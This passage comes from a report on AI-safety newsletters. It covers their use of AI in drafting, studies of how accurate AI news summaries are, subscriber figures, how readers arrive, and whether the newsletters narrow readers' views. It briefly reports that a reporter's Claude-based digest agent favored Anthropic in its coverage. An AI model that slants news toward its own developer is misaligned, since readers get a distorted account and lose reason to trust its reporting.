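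Transformer's editors allow more use of AI than Mowshowitz, who writes his own text and labels any AI answers he quotes. Their policy permits AI in research, drafting and editing, and requires the results to go through the same fact-checking and editing as everything else. The policy doesn't commit them to telling readers which articles AI helped to draft.

### An AI that reads what its user reads

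AI models learn from text collected before a certain date, so they often lack recent news. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, noticed this when he asked Fable about a draft and it didn't recognize "OpenFace", his own nickname for the Hugging Face incident. He began including the posts he had liked on X when he used a model, so that it would have more of the news he knew.

In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Mowshowitz called this "potentially genius" but warned that a model that had read everything he had would understand his obscure references and not flag them, so he would wrongly conclude that the passage was clear. He thinks AI models are better than the average person at piecing together scattered information, so if a model can't work out a reference, many readers won't either. He sometimes leaves one in as a bonus for regular readers, but explains it if his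 argument depends on it.

He also wants the model to assess his argument independently, which is harder if it has seen only the evidence that persuaded him. The drawback is that the model lacks recent news, so he has had to tell Fable several times that xAI has merged with SpaceX. A writer could avoid much of this problem by using a model without the week's news to check whether the post is clear, and a model that searches the web to check the facts.

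The warning also applies to readers whose AI writes a briefing from the sites they already follow, since they will mostly get a shorter version of their usual reading. Likes are a particularly poor guide to what matters. Mowshowitz never enjoys David Sacks's posts, but he makes himself deal with them when the people he follows bring them up. Many posts in his digest never get a like from him, so a briefing based on his likes would probably leave them out.

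### Letting AI write and choose the items

*The reporter who tried to replace herself with a bot* describes a test of whether AI could write part of a digest. In February 2026, Markianos spent 20 hours building a Claude-based agent to do her job at Platformer. She helps write "Following", a section that explains a news story and collects comments on it, much as Mowshowitz does. When she gave Newton her version of an item and the agent's, he picked out hers. In one passage, the agent used seven sentences where she used three. Some of its links led to articles that didn't support its claims, although the claims were true. It also favored Anthropic when it wrote about AI.

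Bias towards Anthropic is a particular problem for safety-minded digests because they often cover the company. Mowshowitz uses Anthropic's models to check his posts, including ones that criticize the company. He can ignore a biased suggestion, but bias would be harder to notice in a draft written entirely by AI. Markianos's impression of one agent is only weak evidence of how common such bias is.

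Her next agent did better. For Platformer's *How much of my boss's job can AI do?*, she used Claude Fable 5 to imitate Newton, drawing on nearly six years of posts and every edit he had made to her articles. It wrote a column she considered "pretty good" about a secret White House framework for AI safety. It made about one factual error in every two columns, a rate she thought wasn't much worse than a human writer's. It was less reliable as an editor. About 70% of its comments were off the mark, compared with about 5% of Newton's, but it worked so quickly that she still found it worth using.

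In *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025) tested AI's ability to choose news, using 20 articles about AI in newsrooms. Human readers had identified 75 examples of AI use in the articles. OpenAI's o3 found 72 of them and listed seven others that the readers hadn't. It was worse at judging which examples were newsworthy. On a five-point scale, its ratings were within one point of the human average 86% of the time, but matched it only 44% of the time.

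In a one-week trial with live news, a reporter who covered the subject rated 20 of the 274 items that o3 had extracted. The model's ratings were within one point of the reporter's less than half the time. The model overrated vague technical novelties and underrated practical effects. Still, three of the items that both rated highly were new to the reporter. Newer models may do better, and no model could have agreed with all the human raters, because they often disagreed with one another.

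### Platformer drops its list of links

Newton thinks AI is already good enough to find links. On 27 April 2026, he announced in Platformer that he was dropping "Side Quests", a list of every link he and his colleagues had found interesting. He said that an automated daily briefing he had built in January found stories while he slept, about as well as he did himself. He expects more people to have AI agents write news digests for them, which would make a list of links worth much less.

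He thinks news analysis may be next. Executives and policy professionals, who are among Platformer's main readers, could have AI write a briefing for their exact jobs and answer their questions about it. He is therefore betting on original reporting, because "almost no one has a second source".

He had other reasons besides AI. Techmeme, a site that collects technology headlines around the clock, already did the job better. Layoffs had left less technology journalism to link to, and he wanted more time for his own reporting. He kept "Following" because readers said they liked it, and it was still running in August.

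Newton's decision is therefore a bad sign for bare lists of links, but not for summaries with commentary, which make up most of Mowshowitz's and Clark's newsletters. Transformer's one-sentence bullets are easier to replace, but it also publishes its own reporting.

### How accurate AI summaries are

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) tested the summary features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. In February and March 2026, each browser summarized the same 13,777 political articles from 15 American news outlets. A language model then compared every sentence of the 41,331 summaries with the original articles. In a sample of 880 sentences, its judgments matched those of human checkers 94% of the time.

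On average, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something the article neither confirmed nor contradicted. Most inaccuracies were loose wording or added background, and the background tended to be true. Edge did best, with 88.3% of sentences supported, and Chrome did worst, with 76.6%. Summaries in the sample averaged nearly ten sentences, so a briefing of ten summaries would contain two or three sentences that contradicted their sources.

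This test measures what a summary contains, so it can miss what the summary leaves out. An AI could omit METR's limit to well-specified tasks, as AP and Transformer did, and still score well. The browsers also toned down 56.1% of the angry articles and 21.2% of the fearful ones. Some readers of safety news would welcome a calmer version, but as Xia and colleagues note, journalists can also use tone to show how urgent or important something is.

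Finding out what has happened is harder than summarizing one article, and closer to a digest writer's job. Three other tests asked chatbots questions about the news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used questions about news from the same day. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports on a test by Forum AI.

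| | EBU | Suzgun and colleagues | Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May–June 2025 | 9–22 February 2026 | Reported in May 2026 |
| Chatbots | Free versions of four | Six | Four |
| Questions | 30 on current affairs, asked by 22 broadcasters in 14 languages | 2,100 on that day's BBC reports, in six languages | More than 3,100 on politics, health care, foreign affairs and other subjects |
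| Main result | 45% of 2,709 answers had a significant problem | The best four chatbots got 90–96% right | Nearly 36% of answers about elections had a factual error |

The results differ partly because the tests measured different things. In the EBU test, journalists marked answers down for missing context and poor sourcing as well as for errors. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% had a significant problem with accuracy. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since chatbots may draw readers away from them. In the BBC's tests, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% to 37%.

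Suzgun and colleagues made their questions easier by offering five possible answers. When they removed the options in a smaller test, the best systems' scores fell by 11–13%. Chatbots that had scored 88–96% on accurate questions got only 19–70% right when the questions contained a subtle false detail, and the most easily misled one accepted the false detail 64% of the time. This is a realistic problem because people often misremember the news they ask about. A digest avoids it because its readers don't have to ask a question, or even know that something has happened.

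### What a writer adds

Many people accept imperfect answers because they are convenient. The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) reports that people who get news from chatbots seem to prefer this to clicking on individual stories, even though they know chatbots make mistakes.

Mowshowitz agrees that writers should try to offer something readers couldn't easily get from a prompt, but he thinks digests will survive because most readers "won't bother to run the prompt". This is true of tools that take as much work as Newton's. The argument is weaker for an automatic briefing, which needs no prompt once someone has set it up, or for a browser with a built-in summary feature.

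Some people will pay for a writer's own selection. Willison published 98 free posts in July 2025. He offers sponsors who pay $10 a month a version that takes ten minutes to read. An AI could condense the free posts for them, but without his judgment of which ones were most important.

A known writer's judgment is also easier to assess. Regular readers of Mowshowitz or Clark can learn what each tends to exaggerate and look up their old forecasts. A chatbot may change with the next update, and its developer may be one of the companies in the news. In her second article for Platformer, Markianos cites the economist Alex Imas's prediction that people will come to value some products partly because humans were involved in making them. She finds this only partly comforting, because she wants people to read her analysis for its quality rather than because a human wrote it. Her concern is reasonable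 because readers who care about AI risk would have little reason to stay with a human writer if an AI's analysis were clearly better and equally independent.

Mowshowitz and Markianos both describe writing as a way of thinking. Mowshowitz told The Cognitive Revolution that he would write his own posts even if a model could, which he says it can't. Markianos thinks that if Claude wrote her first drafts, she would find it much harder to tell whether the angle was her own. This is mainly a reason for writers not to delegate their writing to AI, but it also affects readers who rely on a writer's opinions. For example, Mowshowitz's verdict on a company's safety plan is more useful to them if he has worked through the plan himself than if he has only approved a paragraph about it.

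## Who subscribes and what the numbers show

Public readership figures exist for three of the four newsletters, but some are old and they don't all count the same thing.

Clark writes on his personal website that 70,000 people read Import AI each week. He doesn't date the figure, but his biography on the same page lists two outside roles that ended in 2024, so the page is from that year or later. It probably isn't recent, because it still calls him Anthropic's head of policy, while *Who I Follow* described him in spring 2026 as running the Anthropic Institute.

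Frontier Voices' *Jack Clark*, an AI-generated profile from 2026, gives a much higher figure of over 114,000 subscribers without citing a source. Substack sign-up pages show totals in the same form, so the number may come from Import AI's own page. Clark's figure of 70,000 is more likely an older subscriber count, but both figures could be right if about 70,000 of the 114,000 subscribers read the newsletter in a typical week.

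The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024) reported that the AI Safety Newsletter had more than 24,000 subscribers at the end of 2024, three times as many as a year earlier. In May 2026, the newsletter's sign-up page showed slightly fewer, at over 23,000. One possible explanation is that the center removed addresses whose owners never opened the emails, which would lower the total without losing any readers.

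In its job notice of 9 April 2026, Transformer reported more than 11,000 subscribers and a goal of at least 20,000 by the end of the year. To reach that goal, it would need to add about 1,000 a month.

Mowshowitz gives no subscriber total on his "about" page or in the welcome post he updated in 2026. He comes closest in a post about writing, where he says he has "a lot less" subscribers than the economics blogger Noah Smith, who has over 300,000. Reletter's directory page for his blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, lists it at 95th and 99th in Substack's charts, but chart positions don't show how many subscribers a blog has.

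| Newsletter | Figure | Date | Who stated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import AI | 70,000 readers a week | Undated, 2024 or later | Clark |
| Import AI | Over 114,000 subscribers | 2026 | Frontier Voices, without a source |
| Don't Worry About the Vase | Far fewer than 300,000 subscribers | Undated | Mowshowitz |
| AI Safety Newsletter | Over 23,000 subscribers | May 2026 | AI Safety Newsletter |
| Transformer | Over 11,000 subscribers | April 2026 | Transformer |
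| Future of Life Institute newsletter | Over 70,000 subscribers | December 2025 | Future of Life Institute |

These audiences are modest, even for writing about AI. In 2026, Raschka announced in *200,000 Subscribers* that a blog of long technical articles, mostly about language models, had that many subscribers, more than eight times as many as the AI Safety Newsletter and about 18 times as many as Transformer.

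### What a subscriber count leaves out

A subscriber count includes the email addresses of people who signed up years ago and delete every issue unread. Publishers can estimate how many people open an email, but only roughly, partly because some email programs load images automatically, which can register as an opening even when nobody opened the email. The publishers in the table give only subscriber totals, so a reader can't tell whether Transformer's 11,000 subscribers are more attentive than the AI Safety Newsletter's 23,000.

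Gmail cuts off messages larger than about 102 kilobytes, and Mowshowitz's posts passed that limit long ago. A Gmail user who wants to finish his weekly digest has to open the full version in a browser, so the same person can be both an email subscriber and a web visitor.

Other web visitors never subscribe. The software blogger Sean Goedecke is an extreme case. In *2025 was an excellent year for this blog*, he reported about 700,000 views in December 2025 and just over 2,500 email subscribers, or about 280 views per subscriber. He had offered email for only about seven months, and one person can account for many views, so the true gap between readers and subscribers is smaller. Even so, his mailing list is a poor measure of the size of his audience.

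Mowshowitz's subscriber total can also leave out people who have read him every week for years. On his "about" page, he tells people to subscribe only if they think his posts are worth reading and want them by email. Everything is free on Substack and WordPress, and he cross-posts to LessWrong, where some people prefer the formatting or want to read a second set of comments.

Adding the lists together causes the opposite error, because many people are on more than one. *Who I Follow*, for example, recommends all four of the main newsletters, so its writer could be counted several times. The four publishers that give totals have about 174,000 subscribers combined, using Clark's own figure for Import AI. The number of different people is somewhere between 70,000, if everyone on the shorter lists is also on the longest, and 174,000, if nobody is on more than one list.

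### How readers arrive

Most of what is public about how people find these newsletters comes from Mowshowitz. In *Substack and Other Blog Recommendations*, a post from about 2025, he says that about half of his subscribers came through other blogs' recommendations. Substack's recommendation feature lets a newsletter suggest others to its subscribers. Collins, for example, lists Mowshowitz's Don't Worry About the Vase on his blog's recommendations page, alongside newsletters on evolution and technology, with a "Subscribe" button beside each.

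Mowshowitz wrote that he had never tried to get recommendations and had turned down every offer to trade them. Even so, half his subscribers had come from other blogs' recommendations, and his own recommendations had produced about as many subscriptions elsewhere.

He also reviewed the ten Substacks that had sent him the most readers, apart from those he had already discussed. Only three were mainly about AI: the campaign group ControlAI's newsletter, a series of debates about AI doom, and a newsletter on AI's everyday effects and jobs. Others covered Indian culture and politics, philosophy, economic progress and marketing. At least two had stopped publishing, so some of his readers probably subscribed years ago. They may have come for his writing on Covid or rationality and stayed when he turned to AI.

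This makes the subscriber total harder to interpret, because it includes both people who went looking for news about AI and people who accepted a suggestion while signing up for something else. The second group made less effort to subscribe and may read less of the newsletter.

Mowshowitz is strict about recommending other AI newsletters because he wants his digest to spare people the need to read them. None of the other three main newsletters was on his recommended list, and he put Import AI among the good ones he wasn't ready to recommend. His recommendations therefore added little to the overlap between his subscribers and theirs, though readers could still find the other newsletters through his links.

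An article Mowshowitz published in The New York Times brought him far fewer subscribers than the blogs did. He says nobody could pick out its date on a graph of his subscribers. He compares this with a chart by Lulu Cheng Meservey of sales after different kinds of publicity, in which national outlets had little effect on sales and Substacks had a relatively large one. A likely reason is that someone reading a Substack can add another in seconds, while a newspaper reader has to remember a name and search for it.

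He still thinks the article was worthwhile. He wrote it to make further articles possible and to reach influential people who are otherwise hard to reach. The subscriber graph wouldn't show whether a senator's adviser had read it and changed their mind.

Transformer seeks readers more deliberately. In its April notice, it sought someone to manage its paid advertising on LinkedIn, revamp its referral program and write its social media posts. Advertisers on LinkedIn can choose an audience by employer and job title, which suits a publication that wants to reach decision makers. Because Transformer pays for advertising, its growth partly reflects its advertising budget, as well as how much people like the newsletter.

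Readers may not remember how they found a newsletter. One commenter on Mowshowitz's welcome post, who had followed him since the early days of Covid, guessed that it was through a link from Scott Alexander's blog, a random tweet or an old post about Magic: The Gathering. The commenter liked the gaming posts, but Mowshowitz explains in the welcome post that he mostly stopped writing them because he lost subscribers whenever he published one.

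### Who the readers are

The claim that important people read these newsletters comes mostly from the writers. In *38.4*, Filan's podcast interview from autumn 2024, Hashim said that lots of people in AI, lots of journalists and "quite a lot of policymakers" read Transformer. He gave no numbers, so "quite a lot" could mean thirty people or three hundred. The list was much smaller then and had grown out of a private email to people working on AI, so he was in a good position to recognize names on it, but he was also promoting a young newsletter.

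By April 2026, Transformer was reporting "a particular expansion in DC". This fits Hashim's claim, but Washington also has many lobbyists, think-tank researchers, reporters and employees of AI companies, so the growth could include few government staff.

Clark once claimed that "more than ten thousand experts" read Import AI, in an old description copied in bigkidlab's *Newsletters*. On his website, he now refers simply to 70,000 people. The change is sensible because he can't check the expertise of subscribers to a free newsletter that anyone can join, and a larger audience probably includes a smaller share of specialists.

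Mowshowitz makes the broadest claim about influence. In his Thanksgiving issue, he wrote that many people were listening to his advice "in both public and private". He has also written that some people in the Trump administration are well aware of opinion on Substack and Twitter, and that his writing has opened "various doors" for him. Outsiders can't check most of this, because private advice leaves no public record. His invitation to speak at the Washington conference in November is better evidence, since the organizers presumably expected their guests to want his advice on following AI. But it shows his standing with the organizers rather than who reads him.

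Evidence from readers is scarcer, and it is strongest for journalists and other writers. Clark's website quotes a news article from his time at OpenAI that credits him with having "first flagged" a research paper in his newsletter. The reporter, or someone the reporter spoke to, had evidently found a story through Import AI. Nate Silver, the election forecaster, interviewed Mowshowitz for a book. The economist Tyler Cowen helped Don't Worry About the Vase grow by linking to it, even though Mowshowitz disagrees sharply with him about AI. People who read a newsletter may therefore not share its outlook. Hashim made a similar point about the press when he told Filan that most journalists were very skeptical that human-level AI was possible, let alone close.

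Public endorsements are easier to find but come from a narrow group. *Who I Follow* lists 38 sources on AI, with Mowshowitz, Clark and Transformer in the top ten. The AI Safety Newsletter appears lower down, described as "perhaps the single best place" for the latest safety news. This praise is independent and comes from a heavy reader, but one who also writes a newsletter about AI and so resembles the people recommended more than a typical subscriber. Filan told listeners to "definitely check out" Transformer, his guest's publication, but most hosts recommend their guests' work.

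There is even less public evidence about readers who work at AI companies or in government. Hashim's remark covers both groups without naming anyone. A commenter on Clark's website praised the newsletter while attending a conference in Washington, but didn't say what their job was.

None of the writers supports these claims with a reader survey. Asking subscribers about their jobs would help, though the keenest readers tend to be the ones who answer such surveys. It would be more informative to ask a random sample of congressional staff, or of researchers at AI companies, which newsletters they had read in the past month. That would measure what share of an influential group each newsletter reaches, which matters more to Transformer's purpose than its total number of subscribers. If 5% of its 11,000 subscribers worked in government, those 550 people would be enough to matter in a field as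 small as AI policy, but the subscriber count wouldn't reveal them.

### What people open and what they pass on

View counts give some idea of what subscribers do with the emails. Mowshowitz has written that his posts get similar numbers of views. His most popular posts never get twice as many as a typical one, and his least popular, which are only about AI alignment or policy, get at most 30% fewer.

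This narrow range suggests that most of his readers visit out of habit, whatever the subject. The pattern fits his recent work better than his older posts, some of which spread very widely. His most visited post is still one arguing that car-seat laws discourage people from having a third child.

It also means that most of his audience will at least open a post about the dangers of AI. That is encouraging, since he cares most about that subject, though these are still the posts his readers want least. The figures don't measure how much of a post anyone reads. In his welcome post, Mowshowitz expects most readers to be selective even with the current week's digest, and the commenter who had followed him since Covid had given up on reading everything. This matters more for the weekly digest, where a view could come from someone who read about new coding tools and left before the section on catastrophic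 risk.

The writer Alex Danco has argued that most of a successful post's audience doesn't read it but hears about it from someone who did, and Mowshowitz agrees. He imagines ideas passing through four groups. A few people come up with new ideas, a second group understands and combines them, and a third explains them to the public. The public then passes around a simplified and garbled version, in which he thinks perhaps five words of the original message survive.

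Mowshowitz isn't much troubled by having fewer subscribers than Smith because he thinks a writer's effect depends mainly on getting important points to the few people who will act on them. The theory is reasonable, since one legislative aide can change the text of a bill and most readers can't. But it is also convenient for a writer with a smaller audience, and nearly impossible for outsiders to test, because an aide who uses an idea from a newsletter has no reason to say where it came from.

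*Who I Follow* is the best public example of a subscriber passing on what they read. Its author's own subscribers may get some of Mowshowitz's information and opinions without subscribing to him, but they get a summary of a summary. For example, anyone who relied on Mowshowitz's or Transformer's summary of METR's finding about Anthropic would have passed it on without mentioning that it was limited to well-specified tasks.

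## Whether the selection narrows what readers see

When newsletter writers rely on one another, several newsletters can repeat the same omission without anyone checking the original source. Critics of the AI safety community argue more broadly that the same circle of people, donors and online forums produces, selects and reads the news about AI risk. An idea that started in this group can then come back to it looking like independent confirmation.

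### What the critics say

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues make an academic version of the charge in their 2024 paper *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and people who study human extinction have merged into one "epistemic community". They write that its ways of recruiting members and producing knowledge are "mutually reinforcing", and give the examples of web forums, career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

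Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, has focused on money, estimating in late 2023 that effective altruists' funding of organizations concerned with existential risk from AI came to about half a billion dollars. Carla Zoe Cremer, then a researcher at Oxford, raised a similar worry from inside the movement in 2020, warning effective altruists that preferring to work with people who share their values would weaken the feedback that reveals mistakes.

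These critics wrote about the field rather than its newsletters. They give reasons to suspect that a digest writer who works in the field will choose a narrow range of items, but they didn't count what any digest left out.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) shows what an outsider can add to coverage of METR's report on Anthropic, which both Mowshowitz and Transformer had treated as major news. Salvaggio described METR as having "close ties to the industry it monitors" and said that Anthropic had commissioned the report shortly before selling shares to the public. He also called recursive self-improvement a "speculative concept" and asked what the "self" in it is.

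In one paragraph, Salvaggio mentioned METR's "substantial uncertainty" and Anthropic's redactions, which Transformer's opening bullet had mostly left out. Skeptics have more reason than sympathizers to look for a report's weak points, so someone who reads only sympathizers may miss those weak points.

### Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

In a 2020 paper, *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguished two problems that people often confuse. An epistemic bubble leaves out relevant voices, often by accident, as when someone follows a few favorite writers who happen to agree. In an echo chamber, members learn to distrust outsiders, so they can hear opposing arguments every day without changing their minds.

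Bubbles and echo chambers need different remedies. Hearing from the people who were left out can fix a bubble, but it can strengthen an echo chamber. If insiders have predicted that outsiders will attack them, each attack looks like proof that the insiders understand the world.

Readers in a bubble might never have seen a good argument that AI progress will slow down, because none of the digests linked to one. In an echo chamber, they would have seen the argument but dismissed it, because a writer they trusted had told them that people who make it are dishonest.

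One passage in *AI #194* comes close to the second case. Mowshowitz warned his readers that if 2027 passes without upheaval, some people will say this discredits everyone who thought upheaval possible. He called that argument logically wrong and "usually in deeply bad faith". He also said that the people who make it have usually been wrong about AI's abilities, while those worried about AI have been "shockingly accurate".

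This is the pattern Nguyen describes, since readers learn what the critics will say and why to distrust them before the critics have spoken. But Mowshowitz also did things a writer in a pure echo chamber wouldn't. He said his own side should lose some credibility if 2027 is quiet, told readers to prepare for a fairly normal world in 2029, and thought many forecasters had already changed their estimates too far. His target was also only the people who would use one quiet year to dismiss AI safety forever, not skeptics in general.

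He compared the loss of credibility to what the election forecaster Nate Silver would have suffered if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016, because Silver had given Donald Trump a real chance while others were 99% sure of Clinton. Arithmetic supports this. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 30% chance and another gives it 1%. If the event doesn't happen, the odds that the second is the better forecaster rise by a factor of about 1.4 (0.99 ÷ 0.70). If it does happen, the odds that the first is better rise by a factor of 30.

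A single quiet year should therefore reduce confidence in worried forecasters only slightly, but the effects of repeated misses multiply. After five such misses on separate events, the combined factor against them is about 5.7. A critic who counts missed dates may be reasoning correctly, and readers who have learned to expect bad faith from critics could stop listening just when the count becomes informative.

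The headings show smaller signs that the writers dismiss some views in advance. In *AI #132 Part 2*, Mowshowitz put the head of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, under "The Quest For No Regulations" and summarized the item in the contents list as "Cato Institute CEO says Cato Institute things." This does include an opponent, but the note suggests that his argument just reflects his employer and needs little thought. Clark gave *Import AI 473* the subtitle "Is the wall AI is hitting in the room with us right now?", a joke about people who say that progress is stalling.

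Hashim has treated doubters with more respect. In 2024, he called journalists' skepticism about human-level AI "very justified", because technologists had so often falsely claimed to be changing the world. He wanted reporters to treat powerful AI as a hypothesis and ask what would follow from it. An editor who explains outsiders' doubts in terms they would accept isn't teaching readers to distrust outsiders.

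### Where the writers get their material

Mowshowitz says he always checks the posts of about 500 accounts on X, and that most of what he reads comes from there or from links he finds there. He also relies heavily on the forum LessWrong, where members vote on posts. In his list of recommended blogs, he advised readers to look at recent LessWrong posts with at least 200 points and those the site's editors select. The forum's members therefore help decide what he sees, and he posts his digest on the same forum.

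On the other hand, some of his best sources disagree with him. Apart from X, his best source of links is Marginal Revolution, a blog by the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok. He pays for Stratechery, a business newsletter by Ben Thompson, whom he describes as dismissive of AI's dangers. He also subscribes to Bloomberg and reads The Washington Post, partly to balance The Wall Street Journal.

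He has limited trust in the skeptics. He says Cowen has been putting a "rhetorical thumb on the scale" about AI, and he thinks Robin Hanson, another economist, will amplify almost anything about AI that supports Hanson's own points. In an echo chamber, that distrust would be a reason to stop listening, but he still reads both and says Hanson's posts force him to consider opposing arguments.

He filters out hostile people more than hostile opinions. He blocks freely on X, including people he sees only because someone else reposted them, and says a "hair trigger" is appropriate for anyone who hasn't yet been useful. He keeps some milder opponents on his lists and counts on them to pass along important posts from people he finds too obnoxious to follow. His rule is that he can't dismiss these intermediaries out of hand. This protects him from abuse, but he sees a rude critic's good argument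 only if someone more polite repeats it.

Paywalls also narrow the selection. Mowshowitz sets a high bar for including paywalled sources because few of his readers could read them. This favors free blogs and posts over paid reporting, regardless of the opinions they express.

Transformer's links with the safety community are more social. In *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*, Filan interviewed Hashim at a workshop for alignment researchers that the safety organization FAR.AI ran in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker connected to effective altruism, helped pay for the episode. The host, guest, venue and funder all belonged to the same small field, as the critics would expect.

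The conversation also suggests how an idea can move from private talk into a newsletter. Hashim said people at the workshop were discussing whether AI that could do nearly everything a human can might arrive by the end of 2025. They thought this unlikely but saw a "non-negligible chance". The same phrase appears in Transformer's core views, without a date. It is common enough that this may be a coincidence.

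Hashim told Filan that he deliberately writes down arguments that insiders know but haven't explained well. His example was compute thresholds, rules that apply only to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Although a critic could say that this carries insiders' opinions to policymakers, publishing the arguments also lets opponents see and answer them.

Clark draws on a wider range of institutions, including a paper from RAND and a benchmark from the startups Elorian and Scale AI. But he can also repeat his own ideas. He told subscribers that speeches like the one he gave in Bangkok "draw heavily from the newsletter", and then sent them the speech as *Import AI 477*. Regular subscribers had already read most of its ideas, though these may have been new to the economists and bankers who heard it.

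A newsletter can also draw on many sources and still interpret them one-sidedly. In *Import AI 476*, Clark reported that the best AI model did far worse than people on a visual test. Under "Why this matters", he granted that the test could show AI's weaknesses, but he was more interested in how well the models did on tasks that many people had thought would need different kinds of AI. Both readings are reasonable, but a writer who always prefers the second will find evidence of rapid progress even in a poor score.

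### Recommendations, money and rewards from readers

Recommendations can keep readers within a small group of blogs, and about half of Mowshowitz's subscribers came through recommendations. But he recommends a mix of blogs, including those of Hanson, the libertarian economist Bryan Caplan, and Dominic Cummings, a former adviser to a British prime minister. He says he has important disagreements with most of the writers he recommends.

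The AI part of the list is narrower. He chose five newsletters, including one by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the arrival of superintelligence, and one by the alignment researcher Jan Leike. He wanted more from Leike partly so he could explain why he disagreed. Ethan Mollick's and Timothy Lee's newsletters, which are about using and understanding AI, were among those he called good but wasn't ready to recommend. Someone who followed only his AI recommendations would therefore see a narrower selection than he does.

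The writers also have financial ties to their subjects. Transformer's main funder supports AI safety groups, and Mowshowitz gives advice on grants. In *AI #196*, he thanked people for trusting him to distribute "remarkably large amounts of money" to causes he believes in. A week later, he recommended Lightcone Commons, where he is one of the advisers, to donors too busy to choose for themselves. People who hope for a grant may therefore not voice their doubts about his judgment.

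Audience capture, in which a writer drifts towards whatever existing readers reward, can happen without a funder. Mowshowitz has written that anyone who optimizes mainly for influence ends up with "full audience capture". Readers have pushed him away from writing about games, but he still writes about alignment, one of his least popular subjects. He may care more about the approval of researchers and officials than about page views, but a writer can also drift towards what a small audience rewards.

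The Center for AI Safety's archive page shows how many likes each issue received, which allows a rough test. The table covers the twelve issues from 17 June to 24 November 2026.

| Lead story | Issues | Average likes |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks or escapes | 4 | 45 |
| Everything else | 8 | 29 |

The most popular issue, on attacks against critical infrastructure, had 56 likes, and the least popular, on the midterms, had 16. Editors who chased likes would have published more stories about attacks, but after three issues in a row led with attacks in August and early September, only one of the next six did. This is only weak evidence against audience capture, because the like counts are tiny compared with the more than 23,000 subscribers, and the editors also had to follow events.

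### What research on news diets has found

Some of the best evidence on whether people's choice of news isolates them comes from studies of American politics. In *Quantifying Partisan News Diets in Web and TV Audiences* (2022), Daniel Muise and colleagues analyzed billions of instances of web browsing and television viewing between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that 17% of Americans were in partisan television news audiences largely cut off from the other side, compared with roughly 4% for online news. Most people used a mixture of sources or paid little attention to news.

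In a 2023 paper, *Like-minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tested the effect of showing people less from sources that share their politics. The typical American user got about half of what they saw on Facebook from such sources. In an experiment with 23,377 users during the 2020 election, the researchers cut this material by about a third for a treatment group. This group saw more from the other side, but the researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims.

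David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested a much larger change in people's news. In September 2020, they paid regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week. After a month, these viewers knew different facts than a control group, ranked issues differently and had somewhat different political opinions. Broockman and Kalla traced part of the effect to what they call "partisan coverage filtering", in which each channel leaves out facts that hurt its side. Most viewers returned to their old habits when the payments ended, and the effects largely faded.

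These experiments suggest that reading an occasional skeptical post would change little for a safety-minded reader, while replacing one digest with a very different source for a month might show them facts they had been missing. But party loyalty affects how people react to political news, and opinions about AI risk are less tied to party, so people may change their minds about AI more easily.

### A source audit anyone can repeat

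Readers can measure how widely a digest looks without trusting either the critics or the writers.

1. Take one full issue of each newsletter from the same week and list every link.
2. Remove links to the newsletter's own articles and count them separately.
3. Record the person or organization behind each remaining link, once per issue. For a post on X, this means the person who wrote it.
4. Sort these sources into AI laboratories, safety groups, critics of safety arguments, academics, government, news outlets and others, and work out each group's share.
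5. For each pair of newsletters, divide the number of sources that appear in both by the number that appear in either.

The last figure runs from 0, for no shared sources, to 1, for identical lists. If one newsletter cites 40 sources, another cites 30 and they share 10, they cite 60 different sources between them, and the overlap is 10 ÷ 60, or about 0.17.

All four newsletters came out between 19 and 24 November 2026, so that week would suit a full audit. Transformer Weekly skipped the weeks before and after. The table shows a small trial of the method on the introduction of *AI #197*, from 3 December, and the first five links in the big story of Transformer's 30 October issue.

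| Kind of source | Mowshowitz's introduction | Transformer's first five links |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories | 2 (29%) | 0 |
| Safety or campaign groups | 2 (29%) | 1 (20%) |
| Critics of safety arguments | 0 | 2 (40%) |
| Academics | 0 | 0 |
| Government | 1 (14%) | 0 |
| News outlets | 0 | 2 (40%) |
| Others | 2 (29%) | 0 |
| All outside sources | 7 | 5 |

Half of the 14 links in Mowshowitz's introduction lead to his own posts. Those posts cite other people, but a reader has to click twice to reach those sources and sees his opinion first. The openings of *AI #193* and of Transformer's issue the next day linked only to their writers' own articles.

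The trial's results also depend heavily on the counting rules. Both critics in Transformer's column spoke for the industry's side in a dispute about whether AI would decide votes. Neither was arguing that AI is safe. If "critic" covers only people who doubt that AI risk is serious, Transformer's share of critics falls from 40% to zero. The two lists share none of their 12 authors and organizations, but they share one of eight websites, X, so counting websites instead would raise the overlap from zero to 12.5%.

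These samples are far too small to describe either newsletter, and the issues are nearly five weeks apart, so low overlap is unsurprising. Introductions also differ from the rest of an issue. Most of Mowshowitz's quotations come in later sections, where the share of critics could be much higher.

The same formula, applied to the main stories of the four periods between late August and late October 2026, gives an overlap of 9% between Transformer and the AI Safety Newsletter, 6% between the AI Safety Newsletter and Import AI, and 4% between Import AI and Transformer. The overlap would be much higher if the editors copied one another. But different stories can still come from the same few organizations, so the audit has to count sources too.

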